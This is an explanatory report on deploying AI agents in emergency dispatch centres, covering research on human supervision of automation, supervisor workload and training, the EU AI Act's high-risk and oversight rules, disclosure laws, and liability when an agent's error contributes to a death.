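*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent description of what people do while relaying, a step that can look like pure delay. It studies a control room in Cwmbran, Wales, where a clinician and an allocator decide which patients need a critical care team, which brings intensive care to the scene by helicopter or fast car. The ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the pair send a team to about 15. A researcher spent more than 50 hours in the room, as well as 22 hours noting how the two communicated.

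The pair work from codes that call-takers elsewhere have chosen, and some of the codes don't fit. If a caller begins by saying that someone has fallen, the call-taker follows a script about falls, and the record may show a drop from a low height but not that a heavy object then landed on the patient, causing the more dangerous injury. A short free-text note beside the code sometimes reveals this. Software that acted on the code alone would treat the case as a minor fall.

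When something looks doubtful, the pair can listen to the call and type a question for the call-taker to put to the caller, or ask to speak to the caller afterwards. If the call has ended, they contact the ambulance crew at the scene or ring a bystander. They may also return to a case they have already passed over, because they expect the patient to get worse.

Dispatchers also soften and delay orders. When a first report is worrying, they may warn a team that it will probably have to go, but hold the order until someone at the scene confirms the details. A team that leaves too early may be unavailable to a patient who needs it more. An agent could do the same if its designers thought to give it a "stand by" message as well as a "go" message.

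The two of them volunteered much of the useful information they exchanged. They updated each other on the overall situation about once every four minutes, often unprompted. If an agent sent each fact only to the person who needs it, they would have no occasion to give these updates.

Wilson and colleagues studied one specialist team and did not measure whether its habits helped patients. They also found that intermediaries can be poor at selecting cases. When the ambulance service let call-takers flag cases for the critical care team, they flagged many that didn't need it and missed many that did, and the service removed the function. The researchers think AI could help most at the start, when the pair scan a list of 100 to 250 calls, fewer than 50 of which fit on the screen, and choose which to open. People would still ask the questions and decide when to hold back.

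### The tasks that automation leaves over

The classic argument about supervising machines comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and aircraft, drawing on other people's studies and examples from industry. Bainbridge noted that a designer who distrusts the human operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to that same operator. The operator's remaining tasks are to watch the machine and to take over when it fails, both of which are harder than they sound.

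Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn by trying things and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Like those first supervisors, the dispatchers who supervise AI agents today learned by doing the work themselves, over thousands of calls.

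An operator also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge, to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who receives a call escalated by an AI agent doesn't have that time. For example, a woman whose father is lying on the floor may have been talking to the agent for a minute and think she has already explained everything, while the dispatcher still has to read the transcript.

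Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down readings didn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Dispatchers who have to approve an AI's actions may likewise press the button without noticing what they are approving.

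The half-hour limit probably applies better to some dispatch work than others. It fits a supervisor alone at four in the morning with eight quiet agents well. On a Friday evening, she would have plenty to watch, and would struggle to attend to the right thing.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that a monitor needs skill both to recognise a fault and to take over after finding it. An agency that hopes to supervise its AI agents with cheaper, less experienced staff should expect them to struggle with both.

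### What happened when automation failed in experiments

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI, that automated the task to varying degrees. Then the system failed. Participants who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well before the failure and made decisions more slowly after it. The researchers attributed this mostly to the change from working things out to watching. The effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decisions.

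Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees from low to high, ranked the results, and calculated a score for how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the result consistently rose with automation, and −1 means it consistently fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
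|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help on ordinary days and hurt on bad ones. The scores come from rankings, so they measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much slower or less accurate people became. The workload result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

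The loss after a breakdown looked much worse, with a score of −0.90, in experiments that went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. People arguing for keeping humans in the decision quote this finding most readily, but it is based on very little evidence. Six experiments made that change, and according to the table of results, only two measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and one of her co-authors had worked on both.

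Software also crosses the boundary before it starts acting on its own. When it recommends an ambulance, it already influences the choice, even though a dispatcher still has to accept the recommendation. If the finding holds, agencies have been taking on some of this risk for years by using ordinary CAD recommendations.

### How far the findings carry over

Most of the participants in those 18 experiments were students, and in nearly all cases they had only just learned the task. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear power crews on realistic procedures in a full control room simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

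Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who produced the 2014 analysis, disagreed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* argues that weaknesses in the simulation, measures and results limit what the nuclear study can show. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for the pattern, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The dispute matters to dispatch centres because it is about whether the pattern appears in skilled work.

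The same uncertainty applies to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A centre can change how much effort a correction takes. Software that requires one keystroke to approve a suggestion and six to correct it encourages approval.

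But much of the research on automation bias tested people who had little stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that showed it used paid online workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not show it used experts on tasks close to their own jobs, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak signs. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.) On this evidence, dispatchers should be less prone to the bias than the online workers, because they are experts with a strong stake in the outcome. But they also have an ambulance service's workload, which the online workers did not, and that might make them more prone to it.

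A direct test would settle more than these comparisons can. No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how dispatchers or emergency managers supervising AI agents respond when an agent is made to fail, although a lesser-known one may exist. The Swedish ambulance trial comes closest, but it tested advice on single choices. When Li and colleagues tested their AI dispatcher, physicians graded the conversations after they had ended, so nobody had to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

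A large centre could run the experiment with its own staff. Some dispatchers would supervise simulated agents for two hours, and others would take simulated calls themselves. Then one agent would start recording a wrong street name, or all the agents would go silent. The centre would measure how long each group took to notice the problem and send help, and compare veterans with recent recruits. If Bainbridge was right about fading skills, the gap between the groups should be widest among recruits who have never worked without an agent.

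Until someone does this, the safest findings to carry over are the general ones, that people lose skills they don't practise and correct fewer errors when correcting takes a lot of work. The size of the loss after a failure is much less certain. The experiments also mostly studied complete breakdowns, which are more like an outage than an agent that keeps working but is occasionally wrong.

### Eight agents and one supervisor

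The total time spent on approvals is easy to underestimate. Suppose one supervisor watches eight agents, each agent sends six approval requests an hour, and a check takes one minute on average. The supervisor then checks 8 × 6 = 48 requests an hour, which takes 48 minutes, or 80% of the time.

That seems to leave some slack, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. In a simple model where they arrive at random and the length of the checks also varies randomly, the average wait before a check begins is

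average check × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 minutes.

About one request in nine waits more than ten minutes. Adding agents makes this worse quickly:

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 2.3 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

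Whether the agents still save time depends on how long the step took by hand. If it took one minute, the supervisor could have done all 48 herself in the time she spends approving them, so the agents save nothing. If it took two minutes, the agents save 48 minutes of staff time an hour. But a caller who reached a free dispatcher used to wait two minutes for the step and now waits about five.

The supervisor also has other duties. If she takes over an escalated call for six minutes, about five requests pile up. She can clear only 12 more requests an hour than arrive, so she needs roughly 24 minutes to catch up, provided nobody else escalates a call.

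The model is crude. If every check took exactly a minute, the average wait would be two minutes. If each agent stopped and waited for its answer instead of starting other work, the wait would fall to about 75 seconds, but the agents would get through roughly a tenth less. A centre can also change the arrangement:

- Taking urgent requests first would cut their average wait to about 52 seconds if they made up a tenth of the total. The software would have to recognise them, and a cardiac arrest that it had coded as "asleep, snoring" would stay at the back.
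- A second supervisor sharing the queue would cut the average wait to about 11 seconds, at the cost of another salary.
- Standing permission for harmless steps would remove them from the queue. Halving the requests would bring the wait down to 40 seconds.

The supervisor can also read less before each decision, though nobody will have approved that. If she spends 45 seconds on each check instead of 60, the average wait drops from four minutes to just over one. A conscientious person with callers waiting has a good reason to do this, but managers who track only waiting time would be rewarding her for skimming.

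Research on workload gives mixed support to the idea that supervising a task is easier than doing it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer's too. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), participants doing a fast-changing control task reported a heavier workload with more automation. Half of the 12 experiments in the 2014 analysis that measured reported workload found a reduction. Supervising could be restful in some centres and exhausting in others, and the number of agents each person supervises may matter more than the agents themselves.

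### Fewer calls, but harder ones

Many agencies are short of staff, so anything that saves staff time is attractive. In the PowerDMS survey published in June 2026, more than 80% of respondents reported at least one sign of strain, such as vacancies, overtime or staff leaving. Hiring is also slow. Nearly half of agencies said that background checks alone take 30 to 90 days, and an AI agent can start work sooner than a new recruit.

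Agents could also take over tedious work that few people would miss. Mark43, which sells dispatch and records software, surveyed 487 American police officers, firefighters, ambulance workers and emergency call-takers in October 2025. It reports that 99% had to copy or retype information from one system into another. An agent that did this reliably would save dispatchers time and take away little work that requires judgement.

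Management decides how to use the time that automation saves. Participants in Følstad and colleagues' evacuation case saw that a venue could either keep its staff and improve safety or cut staff and stay as safe as before. One gave the example of each person monitoring five times as many cameras.

The same choice determines how many distressing calls each dispatcher takes. For example, a centre might receive 1,000 non-emergency and 800 emergency calls a day, roughly San Diego County's mix, and have 20 dispatcher shifts to cover them. In this example, the agent takes only non-emergency calls.

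| Non-emergency calls the agent takes | Share of remaining calls that are emergencies | Emergency calls per dispatcher, same staff | Emergency calls per dispatcher, staff cut in line with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 45 |
| 70% | 73% | 40 | 65 |

If the centre keeps its staff, each dispatcher handles no more emergencies than before and has longer gaps between them. If it cuts staff in proportion to the fall in calls, an effective agent could leave each remaining dispatcher with over 60% more emergencies per shift. Such a cut would be crude planning, because emergency calls take longer, but a budget office that sees a 39% drop in calls may well propose it.

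Even with the same staff, a dispatcher's day would feel different if AI handled the routine calls. After talking a mother through a failed resuscitation, a dispatcher who takes a complaint about a parked car gets a few minutes in which little can go wrong. Some dispatchers may value that, while others would much prefer an actual break. A centre could use part of the time it saves to guarantee ten minutes away from the console after a fatal call, which would protect against burnout better than relying on the next call being routine.

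A sense of control may also affect dispatchers' stress and health. Bainbridge describes a preliminary study of industrial control rooms in which operators had lower stress and better health when the process was more controllable, and higher stress when they often needed to take actions that they couldn't take directly at the controls. The study was correlational, so it can't establish cause, but a dispatcher who knows which ambulance to send and has to get an AI agent to accept that choice is in a similar position.

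### Learning the job without the easy calls

A new call-taker usually learns on calls where mistakes do little harm. A rambling complaint about a barking dog lets her practise interrupting politely, getting an address and typing while listening, all of which she needs on emergency calls. If an agent takes 70% of non-emergency calls, a trainee would need more than three weeks to hear as many of them as she used to hear in one. The calls that reach her would also be the odd or angry ones that the agent couldn't handle.

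Simulated callers could replace some of this practice. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) reports on a sustained deployment at one American city's emergency communications agency. The AI plays the caller, checks whether the trainee followed the protocol, and supports a discussion afterwards. The researchers conclude that AI is most valuable when it spreads experts' knowledge without displacing human judgement. They want later studies to test whether such training affects certification, how long recruits stay, and how well they handle live calls, which a centre would need to know before relying on simulation in place of real calls.

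Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. In a dispatch centre, each dispatcher could take ordinary non-emergency calls for one hour of a 12-hour shift, or about 8% of their time. This would also give the centre a regular sample of the calls its agent normally handles.

She was more cautious about simulators for rare disasters, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Operators should therefore practise general problem-solving as well as set responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. A dispatcher who has learned only to check that an agent followed the script would be unable to help if the script was wrong.

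Practising with automation failures may help too. Onnasch and her colleagues mention earlier research which found that trainees who experience a failure work differently with the automation afterwards. None of the 18 experiments they analysed included such training, so operators who have experienced failures might do better than the averages from those experiments. A trainer could give an AI agent's supervisor this experience by planting errors in her queue and showing her afterwards which ones she approved.

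All of this costs money, and Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. An agency that counts the staff hours its agent saves should subtract the hours its staff spend maintaining the skills to take over from it.

Few agencies seem ready for this. In the PowerDMS survey, half had no AI policy and 66% had given no formal AI training. Other answers suggest that the problem extends beyond AI. Among respondents, 46% said they needed to understand their staff's training needs and gaps better, 35% still used paper for things like training and compliance records, and only 23% felt very prepared to manage organisational change. They named burnout, poor communication and lack of support from employees among the main obstacles to change.

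The survey recommends clear AI policies, training programmes and better data on skills. This advice may be right, but PowerDMS and its parent company, NEOGOV, sell software for these purposes. The 66% figure probably overstates the gap, because most respondents did not use AI in their daily work, and an agency without AI has less need to train people in it. The published figures also don't show whether dispatch centres are better or worse prepared than police departments.

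### What staff, unions, managers and vendors want

Vendors report strong support for AI among the people who would use it. In Mark43's survey, 93% of first responders supported their own agency using AI to work better, and 79% of those in law enforcement considered human oversight essential. Mark43 doesn't give separate results for dispatch staff. If they made up a quarter of the sample, there would be only about 120 of them, and their results could be off by nine points either way. The question was also very general, and someone who would welcome help with typing reports may feel differently about supervising eight agents.

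Dispatchers' own views are harder to find. The emergency communications staff in the December 2026 survey wanted AI to start with routine tasks, which could reflect enthusiasm or worry. The union in Hamilton County, Ohio, objected that the county had not bargained over its AI agent. Making the agent more accurate would not resolve that objection, because it is about who decides. In the evacuation case, Følstad and colleagues found that operational staff were concerned about their jobs.

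Managers tend to describe the change as a move to higher-level work. Kates and Martuscello call adopting AI a necessity and expect it to free people for strategic work and for dealing with the public. They also want agencies to redesign the work, retrain staff and stay able to do tasks by hand, partly because many AI systems need a network connection. The crisis managers whom Følstad and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar. One hoped for "smart systems that can do some of the thinking for us" but wanted to be able to stop them.

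Nearly everyone in these accounts wants human oversight, but hardly anyone says how many AI agents one person should oversee. Vendors can promise a human in the loop without paying for that person's time, and managers can accept the promise without changing staffing levels. A union that wants to protect its members and callers could bargain over the number of agents per supervisor, staffing levels after call numbers fall, time away from the console after a traumatic call, and paid hours for practice. It could also ask for the right to switch to manual operation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched to manual.

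## Law, professional standards and liability

European law will soon require human oversight of AI that sorts emergency calls, though it won't limit how many agents one person may supervise. American centres work under a mix of state laws, voluntary standards and contracts, many of which predate AI agents.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on AI systems whose listed uses it calls high-risk. Point 5(d) of the list, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", or to dispatch first responders such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews or prioritise their dispatch. It also covers systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

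High-risk systems remain legal, but their developers must manage the risks, show that the systems are accurate enough and document how they work. Organisations that use these systems, such as dispatch centres, have separate duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what point 5(d) covers:

| System | Draft classification |
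|---|---|
| Alerts a call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency during a call | High-risk |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, leaving a person to choose the next one | High-risk |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Outside point 5(d) |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
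| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt, because it only organises facts |

The first example closely resembles the Copenhagen cardiac arrest tool, which only gave advice. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, and a developer can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output. The Commission also treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so dividing the work among an address agent, a symptom agent and a priority agent would not avoid the category either.

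A transcript that highlights "not breathing" may influence a call-taker as much as an alert does, but only the alert is clearly high-risk. Point 5(d) doesn't mention warnings to the public, so an agent that sent evacuation messages could fall outside it, although one mistake could affect far more people than a misdirected ambulance.

The guidelines are not binding. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the final version will not be binding either, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

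### Whether a non-emergency line counts

Suppose a company sells an agent for a European city's non-emergency line and promises that the agent will transfer emergencies to a person immediately. The Act doesn't define an emergency call, and none of the draft examples covers such a line.

The company could argue that it built the agent for routine questions and that the transfer is only a safeguard. On this view, calling the agent high-risk would punish developers for adding a useful feature. The argument has some merit because the classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do.

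An agent on a non-emergency line must judge which calls are emergencies before it can transfer them. The Commission's draft treats AI that makes this judgement for a queue of emergency calls as high-risk, even when a person chooses which call to take next. The agent on the non-emergency line may be less safe, because it can end a call that no person has heard.

The draft also suggests borrowing a definition from EU telecommunications law, which describes an emergency communication as one between a caller and a public safety answering point, made to obtain emergency relief. If the collapsed man's daughter dials the non-emergency number by mistake and the same centre answers both lines, her call seems to meet that definition because she still wants an ambulance, whereas a complaint about parking does not.

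An agent that decides which calls to escalate therefore probably falls within point 5(d), and a centre would be wise to plan for that. An agent that moves urgent callers up a queue, as San Diego County's does, is even more likely to fall within it. An agent that only gave out opening hours and put everyone else through to staff would probably fall outside. However, it would not help get the daughter to the front of the queue, so it could be less safe despite carrying fewer legal duties.

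### What the overseer must be able to do

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
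- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

This doesn't require anyone to approve each action in advance. An agent with standing permission to send an ambulance could comply if the dispatcher can see what it has done, recall the crew and stop the agent. A call that the agent has wrongly closed is harder to reconcile with the requirement, because a dispatcher can't reverse a decision she doesn't know about.

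Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The law does not require this double confirmation when AI lowers the priority of an emergency call.

The centre must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisational chart does not prove compliance. It says a centre should be able to show who reviews the system, what they may decide, when they must intervene and what happened when the system went wrong.

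The duty to provide support, read strictly, could limit how many agents one person oversees. A supervisor who is allowed to stop an agent but is also ordered to keep every wait below two minutes has little real authority on a busy night.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. In a dispatch centre, a developer could warn staff about over-reliance in a training video, but managers could still allow them only 15 seconds for each approval.

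Other parts of the Act apply to software that monitors staff. An AI tool that scores call-takers' performance would probably be high-risk under the employment rules, but one that points out a possible mistake only to the call-taker may not be. CISA's American examples include tools that look for signs of strain among staff. In Europe, a tool that infers workers' emotions from their voices could breach an existing ban, unless the centre uses it for medical or safety reasons.

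### December 2027, or as late as 2030

The high-risk rules were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Systems already on the market or in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. But developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A public dispatch centre that started using an agent in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before the duties applied to it.

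This gives agencies a reason to buy early and perhaps to avoid improvements that count as a significant change. A developer may replace the language model behind an agent several times in three years. Whether a new model changes the design significantly could matter a great deal, so it would help an agency to specify in the contract who must decide.

The law also lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, together with organisations that might use them. These tests could provide some of the missing evidence from live calls, but they normally require participants' informed consent, which callers can hardly give during an emergency.

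### Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was not postponed in the same way, and has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that talk directly to people, whether or not they are high-risk. DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, counts voice assistants and AI agents among these systems. The Act exempts some systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, but not those that the public uses to report a crime. An agent on a police reporting line must therefore disclose that it is AI, unless this is already obvious.

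*The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains a separate rule that organisations must tell people when AI is used to recognise their emotions, for example to assess stress. This could apply to an agent that transfers callers because they sound upset. An agent that reacts only to callers' words, such as "I want a person", is probably not recognising emotion in the legal sense.

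US disclosure rules vary by state. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 requires government agencies, including local ones, to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even if it would be obvious. California has required state agencies to disclose generative AI when they use it to communicate with people about government services, and to do so at both the start and the end of a phone call. That law doesn't appear to bind San Diego County's sheriff, whose office is not a state agency. California's older law on bots concerns online attempts to mislead people about a purchase or a vote, so it seems unlikely to apply to a call reporting a stolen bicycle.

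A short disclosure can also help a centre catch emergencies. "This is an automated assistant. If anyone is hurt or in danger, say so now" takes about five seconds and prompts the caller to mention the most important fact first. Some callers will ask for a person as soon as they hear it. A centre that hides the automation to improve its resolution rate takes that choice away from them, even where the law allows such concealment.

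### Federal rules and local dispatch centres

In April 2025, the White House's budget office issued rules on federal agencies' use of AI. They set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Under the rules, AI that performs safety-critical functions in emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide for human oversight and appeals.

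These requirements would be sensible for a county's voice agent, but they bind federal agencies, not county dispatch centres. They could apply to an emergency call centre on a military base or in a national park. The federal government can influence local centres more directly by attaching conditions to grants.

CISA's 2025 fact sheet has a wider audience and less legal force. It advises that bringing AI into a dispatch centre requires significant evaluation of the effects on operations, security, resilience and the centre's ability to work with other systems. Ignoring this advice would not in itself break a federal rule, but a lawyer might later ask the centre's director to explain the decision.

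Many states set training or certification requirements for people who take 911 calls. If an AI agent questions the caller and gives first-aid instructions, a court or regulator may have to decide whether those requirements apply to the software, the person supervising it, or neither.

### An adopted standard and one in preparation

Professional standards fill some of the gap. The public-safety association APCO International announced in October 2025 that it was creating a standard called *Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Integration into the Emergency Communications Center*. In its call for volunteers, APCO listed training, cybersecurity, legal and ethical questions, staff mental health and implementation among the topics. APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* later reported that the association had formed a working group. Neither step gives centres anything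 to comply with, so a vendor that claims to follow this standard should be able to point to an approved text.

APCO and NENA, the 911 association, have adopted a standard on quality assurance, which covers how a centre reviews calls and improves its work. APCO says the 2025 revision (1.107.2-2025) expands the guidance on AI and automation. APCO developed it through a process accredited by the American National Standards Institute. Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a family that sues can still use one as evidence of what a careful centre would have done.

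Reviewing a small share of calls works better for human call-takers than for AI agents. In the earlier example, a centre received 1,500 non-emergency calls a day, and the agent resolved 20% of them and wrongly closed about 55 emergencies a year. If reviewers checked a random 2% of the resolved calls, a common target for human call-takers, they would listen to about 2,200 calls a year and could expect to find only one of the 55 emergencies. They would find more by concentrating on calls that mention an injury.

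### Who may have to answer for a death

Suppose the agent records the collapsed father as "asleep, snoring" and assigns the call low priority, a dispatcher approves the entry, and the father dies. His family could try to hold the dispatcher, the agency or the vendor responsible.

Public employers usually defend dispatchers who are sued over ordinary mistakes at work and pay any damages. Many states also protect call-takers from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully. A dispatcher may still face discipline or, rarely, prosecution. In 2008 a jury convicted a Detroit operator of wilful neglect of duty after she treated a five-year-old's call about his collapsed mother as a prank.

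In much of the United States, a government's general duty to provide emergency services does not entitle a particular person to damages when help fails to come. A court may award damages, however, if the agency promises help and the caller relies on that promise. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman near Buffalo, New York, reported a burglar, and the call-taker told her that help would come "right away". He had written down the wrong house number and assumed the wrong town. Police found no such address and ended their response, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an award of $800,000.

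An AI agent that says "help is on its way" could create the same kind of reliance, perhaps thousands of times a year. This is another reason to let it say so only after CAD has accepted the request.

Giving incorrect routine information can also lead to liability. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), a receptionist at a London hospital told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty. The receptionist, like an AI agent that answers questions about waiting times, had no medical role.

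American courts are often more willing to shield governments from liability for policy decisions than for careless execution. They might protect a county that decided to buy an AI agent, but be less likely to protect it if managers ignored forty reports that the agent was getting spoken addresses wrong.

An agency's immunity may extend to its vendors. A US federal statute gives a 911 centre's vendors at least as much protection for mobile calls as state law gives them for landline calls. This protection less clearly covers an AI agent on a non-emergency line. Vendors might therefore want calls on that line to count as emergency calls in an American lawsuit, though they would prefer the opposite in Europe.

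The EU is also making it easier to claim compensation from developers. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, new rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI agent need not prove that its developer was negligent. The person must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though a court can presume these in some difficult cases.

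A dispatch centre is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A dispatch centre might still win a similar case by claiming public-sector immunity, which an airline does not have.

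### Contracts and records

A contract usually can't stop a bereaved family from suing, but it affects who pays. Software suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a county that pays $150,000 a year, as San Diego County does, would have to pay $4.85 million of a $5 million judgment. A vendor confident enough to advertise a 71% resolution rate should be willing to discuss a higher cap for calls that its agent wrongly resolves.

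The agency also needs the right to see the logs. European users of high-risk AI must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but IAPP explains that this applies only to logs under their control. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the agency may have little to keep unless the contract gives it a copy.

Six months can also be too short a time to keep records. A family in the EU will generally have three years to bring a product claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In California, people usually have six months just to file the initial claim against a public body for a death or injury. The centre should therefore keep the recording and log of any call that ends in serious harm until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. It should also record which version of the agent took the call, because a newer version may respond differently to the same words.

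State public records laws may let families and journalists request this material too. Protecting medical details and callers' identities will often justify removing parts of it. A vendor's wish to keep its error rate secret is a much weaker reason, especially when the public has no other way to learn how often the agent fails.

### Blame and control

The dispatcher who approved "asleep, snoring" is the easiest person to identify because her name is in the log next to the approval. The people who designed the screen, set the workload and trained the model may not appear in the log.

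In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even with little control over the system, and so protect the system and its makers. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A control room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. A dispatcher who approves a summary without hearing the call is in a similar position, since the screen shows only what the agent concluded.

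Elish also discussed the automated Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Watching the road was her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers, and prosecuting only the driver did not address those problems.

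The case for naming a responsible person is still strong. Someone who expects to answer for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test it, read the complaints and refuse to expand its powers too soon. If no one is named, the vendor can blame the agency's settings, the agency can blame the vendor's model, and both can blame the caller's unclear words. Immunity makes this worse, because a family may be unable to force an explanation by suing.

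Both arguments can be right if the agency names the people who had control. That will often be a director or a vendor's engineer instead of the dispatcher nearest the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who had the best chance to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The vendor knew that the agent misread vague symptoms and did not tell the agency | The vendor |
| The agency let the agent close medical calls without testing it on them | The director who set the action limits |
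| The dispatcher had the recording and enough time, but ignored an obvious warning | The dispatcher |
| The dispatcher had ten seconds and only the agent's summary | The managers who set the workload and approved the screen |

An agency can agree on such a table with its vendor and the dispatchers' union before the agent takes its first call. If nobody is willing to be named as responsible for a kind of mistake, the agent shouldn't yet be allowed to take actions that could cause it.
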